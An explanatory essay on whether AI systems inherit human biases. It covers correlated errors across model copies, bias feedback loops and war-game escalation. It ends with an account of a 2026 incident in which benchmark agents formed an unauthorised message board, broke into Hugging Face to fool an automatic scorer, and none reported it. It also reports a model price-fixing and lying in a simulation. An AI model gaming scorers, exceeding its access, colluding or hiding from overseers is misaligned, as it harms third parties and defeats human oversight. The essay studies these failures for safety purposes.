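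Suppose 1,000 hospitals each estimate how many extra beds they will need in winter, and each estimate is typically 10 beds too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 316 beds, which is 10 times the square root of 1,000. If every hospital uses the same model and it makes the same 10-bed error everywhere, the total is wrong by 10,000 beds.

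Even a weak correlation between the errors can make the total much less accurate. If *n* estimates each have a typical error of *s*, and any two errors have a correlation of *c*, their total has a typical error of *s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*). With a correlation of only 0.1, the hospitals' total is typically wrong by about 3,200 beds.

This argument is strongest for errors that people don't share. If every human planner already underestimates by 4 beds, the country is 4,000 beds short, and a model with exactly the same bias would leave the shortage unchanged. The model would do more harm if it exaggerated the bias, as models do with some human biases, or if it had a fault that few or no planners had before.

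Copying can also remove dissent. Suppose 700 people are drawn into a crime, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The probability that nobody does is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about one in 1,100. If 700 copies of a model all make the same decision, with a 1% chance that it is to report, the probability that none of them does is 99%.

Some inherited weaknesses are also easier to exploit in a machine. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary persuasion tactics, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, changed what models would do. A con artist must persuade each victim separately, but someone who finds a message that works on one copy of a model can send it to all the others.

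The best reply is that a shared fault is easier to correct, because a developer can update every copy of a model at once, while retraining 1,000 planners could take years. But someone has to notice the fault first, and that is harder when every hospital is ten beds short, because no hospital looks different from the others.

### Biases that return to people

In the hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues (2025) described earlier, people copied a biased model's racial preferences. Participants who worked without AI chose candidates of different races about equally often, so the preferences evidently came from the model. Glickman and Sharot (2025) trained an algorithm on people's slightly biased judgements, and it exaggerated the bias. People who then worked with the algorithm became more biased, and their bias grew more than that of people who had dealt with other people.

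Marin-Llobet and colleagues expect biases that pass back and forth like this to grow with each generation of models. Whether they do depends on whether the model exaggerates people's errors or reduces them. Suppose people's estimates are 3 points too high, and a model trained on them exaggerates the error by half, to 4.5. If people then move 40% of the way towards the model, their error becomes 3.6. After five such rounds, it reaches about 7.5. If the model instead halved people's error, the first round would reduce it to 2.4, and later rounds would keep reducing it.

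### Escalation in war games

War games are a common example of how an inherited flaw could become deadly. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of rival countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

The simulations had no human players, so they don't show that the models were more warlike than people, or that they got the tendency from people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and how the researchers set up the game. All the models in these studies are now old.

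Rivera and colleagues suspected that the training text was partly to blame, because scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they back down. If so, the models inherited a bias in what people write about, which may not reflect how people behave in a crisis.

### Goals unlike ours

Yudkowsky expected in 2001 that AI would lack human instincts, and he is now more pessimistic about what it might have instead. He and Nate Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that training will give AI goals that seem pointless and alien to us. They argue that human extinction would be a side effect of an AI pursuing those goals.

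Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to strengthen whatever most easily improves the score, and they expect the resulting behavior to differ from what the developers wanted once the AI is more capable and has more options. They argue by analogy with evolution. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so natural selection produced squirrels with an urge to hide nuts, though they probably know nothing about winter. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that people have made silent. Evolution produced mechanisms that were easy to find and that worked in the animal's usual surroundings. A taste for sugar likewise worked for our ancestors until people learned to make sweets.

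If they are right, removing human biases from an AI would only help it pursue its strange goal more effectively.

Their explanation of the sweet tooth also suggests an objection. Taste buds evolved before our ancestors had any concept of nutrition, so evolution could not attach a reward to that concept. But a language model already represents concepts like health and honesty when post-training starts, and training might easily strengthen them.

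The supplement's partial answer is that the training data doesn't distinguish between the goal of helping people and the goal of getting them to say they were helped. The ratings never favour the first goal, because both earn the same reward when raters judge correctly, and the second earns more when a rater mistakes flattery for help.

This is a good answer, but it gives human flaws more than a minor role. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a model's tendency to flatter with a squirrel's urge to hide nuts. Training rewards flattery because people like it, so in this case a human weakness helped determine which strange goal the model acquired.

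Human flaws also matter in the people who control a machine, because a machine without those flaws could still serve people who have them. Chatham House's *Combining AI’s Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019) called human-like robots a distraction and said the threat comes from superintelligent machines combined with human selfishness.

### Familiar faults

Marks and colleagues, who think of an AI assistant as a character learned largely from human text, are more hopeful about inheritance because they expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits like ambition, paranoia and resentment, which people know how to look for. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, which anyone who has investigated human businesses would know to check for.

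Inheritance also helps auditors. People have written a great deal about deception, and researchers can use that writing to find how a network represents deception, then watch for the same activity while the assistant works. Anthropic does this before releasing a model, for a list of traits that its researchers choose. Researchers would have no such examples for a strange goal of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and it probably wouldn't be on the list.

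A familiar fault can still be serious. Marks and colleagues point out that a network might portray an assistant as resentful if the assistant believes people have mistreated it, and that a resentful assistant might sabotage its developer. Partly to avoid this, they recommend treating the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, a precaution that a machine with nothing like resentment wouldn't need.

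Human examples are also lacking where an AI's situation is unlike ours. Few characters in fiction are comfortable with being switched off or have to coordinate with thousands of copies of themselves. Until developers add such characters to the training data, it is hard to predict which human reactions an assistant will borrow there.

### Testing before theory

Engineers often build things before anyone can explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics. Engineers also learned from boilers that burst, an approach that works when people notice failures and survive them.

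Even researchers who are alarmed by inherited bias often prefer regulation to waiting for a theory of cognition. Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest rules modeled on those for other products. Each new model would have to be no more biased than the last, just as new refrigerators must meet rising efficiency standards. A biased model could be kept out of high-stakes uses, like a drug with side effects, and its developer could pay a tax that grew with the bias. Regulators could apply these rules without knowing where the bias comes from, as long as they could measure it reliably.

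Whether a test finds a flaw depends on the people who design it. If each of five testers misses a particular flaw one time in five, and their misses are independent, all five miss it about one time in 3,100. If they miss it because of a bias they all share, all five miss it one time in five, and adding more testers with the same bias doesn't lower that rate.

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes how human biases could affect AI safety work. Availability bias may lead policymakers to underrate the risk of human extinction because they can recall no example of it. A team preparing a product may set its safety goals around a few obvious harms and never look for others. People who neglect base rates may judge a project's chances by its most impressive demonstration rather than by how often similar projects have failed.

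These biases could also make people too worried. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger, and repeated headlines can make a claim seem true regardless of the evidence. Roy-Stang and Davies reviewed existing research and suggested experiments. They gave examples of where testers could go wrong, but they didn't measure these biases in people who work on AI, so their paper doesn't show how often testers make these mistakes.

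Some remedies take little effort. A company can make its developers write down many possible harms before choosing which to address. Someone who writes a report for a board can give each member the options in a different random order, so that no option benefits from always coming first. Both remedies require knowing that the bias exists, but not being able to explain it. To detect a bias nobody knows about, testers would need a check that doesn't rely on their own judgement, such as records of how past forecasts turned out.

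### Waiting for a better understanding of people

If researchers understood human cognition better before building an AI, they would know more about which human habits to look for in it, and perhaps how to tell a person's mistakes from their values.

Waiting until human cognition is understood could take a very long time, since researchers have had the roundworm's wiring map for 40 years and still can't explain even the worm. There is also no agreed way to tell when cognition has been understood, so a promise to wait could mean waiting forever or stopping whenever it suited someone to say the work was done. In the meantime, human doctors and judges would go on making errors that a good machine might avoid.

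Better knowledge of the mind could also bring advanced AI closer. If Byrnes is right, understanding how the cortex learns before understanding how kindness works would create the hazard that waiting was supposed to prevent. Research on social instincts, or on how people's mistakes differ from their wishes, looks safer to pursue early because it is less useful for making machines more capable.

A delay also helps only if other developers join it, since otherwise it mostly changes who builds the machine. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for backing off at once, but its reason is that nobody can reliably give a machine the goals they want, a problem that a complete theory of human bias wouldn't solve.

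### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study the risks of AI.

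OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Many of them had tasks they could not do as instructed, and while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never switched on.

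Much of the agents' behavior looks human. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another asked the others for consent before emailing a stranger from a hijacked account, and dropped the idea when one of them objected. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. Gizmodo described the episode in terms of groupthink, altruism and peer pressure. It quoted Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher not involved in the investigation, as surprised by how altruistic the agents were.

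The altruistic volunteers often gave up less than it appears. Some thought they had little or no chance of passing anyway, and one called its sacrifice rational for that reason. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

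OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains the best evidence that training on scored tasks produced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating became more common during it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received full reward. During one of the main model's training runs, agents also probed off-limits systems more often. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

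The tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. According to a passage of OpenAI's report quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, so the model may have been especially prone to keep going regardless.

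Cotra, one of the three investigators, told Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast that she thinks the agents got concepts such as sacrifice and the collective from human text, and their determined pursuit of goals from reinforcement learning. She considers their drives alien in many ways. But agents would accept a loss only when it helped the others a lot, which struck her as very human. Patel suggested that earlier training might have rewarded agents as a group, which could teach the same trade-off without any human example.

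*Liquid intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that when a model reads text by another model that isn't working against its task, it may treat that text as part of its own work. The group would then be something like a single agent in many pieces. This could explain both why the agents cooperated and why they didn't report one another, without appealing to loyalty or shared reward. The post presents this as an unproven hypothesis.

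Cotra's division fits the evidence fairly well. The agents' overriding interest in a test score is hard to trace to human nature, and OpenAI's training records show how it could have developed. But training can only reward behaviour that a model already tries, and many first attempts probably come from human text. OpenAI guesses that the message boards began as an extension of training with an official collaboration tool.

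### What the incident implies for the wider dispute

The incident supports the worry about copies. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that such misbehaviour may be dangerously correlated across copies of a model. These agents also read the same messages, so being copies doesn't fully explain their agreement. Some of them thought they had no way to contact anyone, although they didn't look for one.

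It gives mixed support to the hope that familiar faults will be easy to catch. The agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer, in words a person could follow. Yet agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and OpenAI didn't act on them until July. The agents' motives don't match the ambition or resentment that Marks and colleagues tell auditors to expect. The agents hardly thought about people and rarely tried to deceive them. Cotra doubts that this was a fixed trait. The agents had planned around a research paper that described an automatic scorer, and she thinks they would probably have planned just as hard to deceive human checkers if the paper had described those.

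Testing in more realistic conditions might have produced different results. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also says the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI reached both conclusions after the event.

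The investigation itself had a shared blind spot. No person could have read all the transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and Wijk told The Indian Express that its analysis was "very credulous". The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes.

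The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that point comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. There is also no human comparison. To get one, organisers of a hacking contest could give skilled people impossible tasks and a shared message board, then count how many joined an attack that broke the rules and how many reported it.

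The more direct experiment would use versions of the main model saved at different points in training. If an early version given the same impossible tasks worked with its peers as readily as the final one, pretraining would look like the main source of that habit. If the habit appeared only after many rounds of rewarded cheating, training on scored tasks would look like the cause. Outsiders couldn't run these tests because OpenAI had shut the model down, but the company still holds saved versions in restricted storage.
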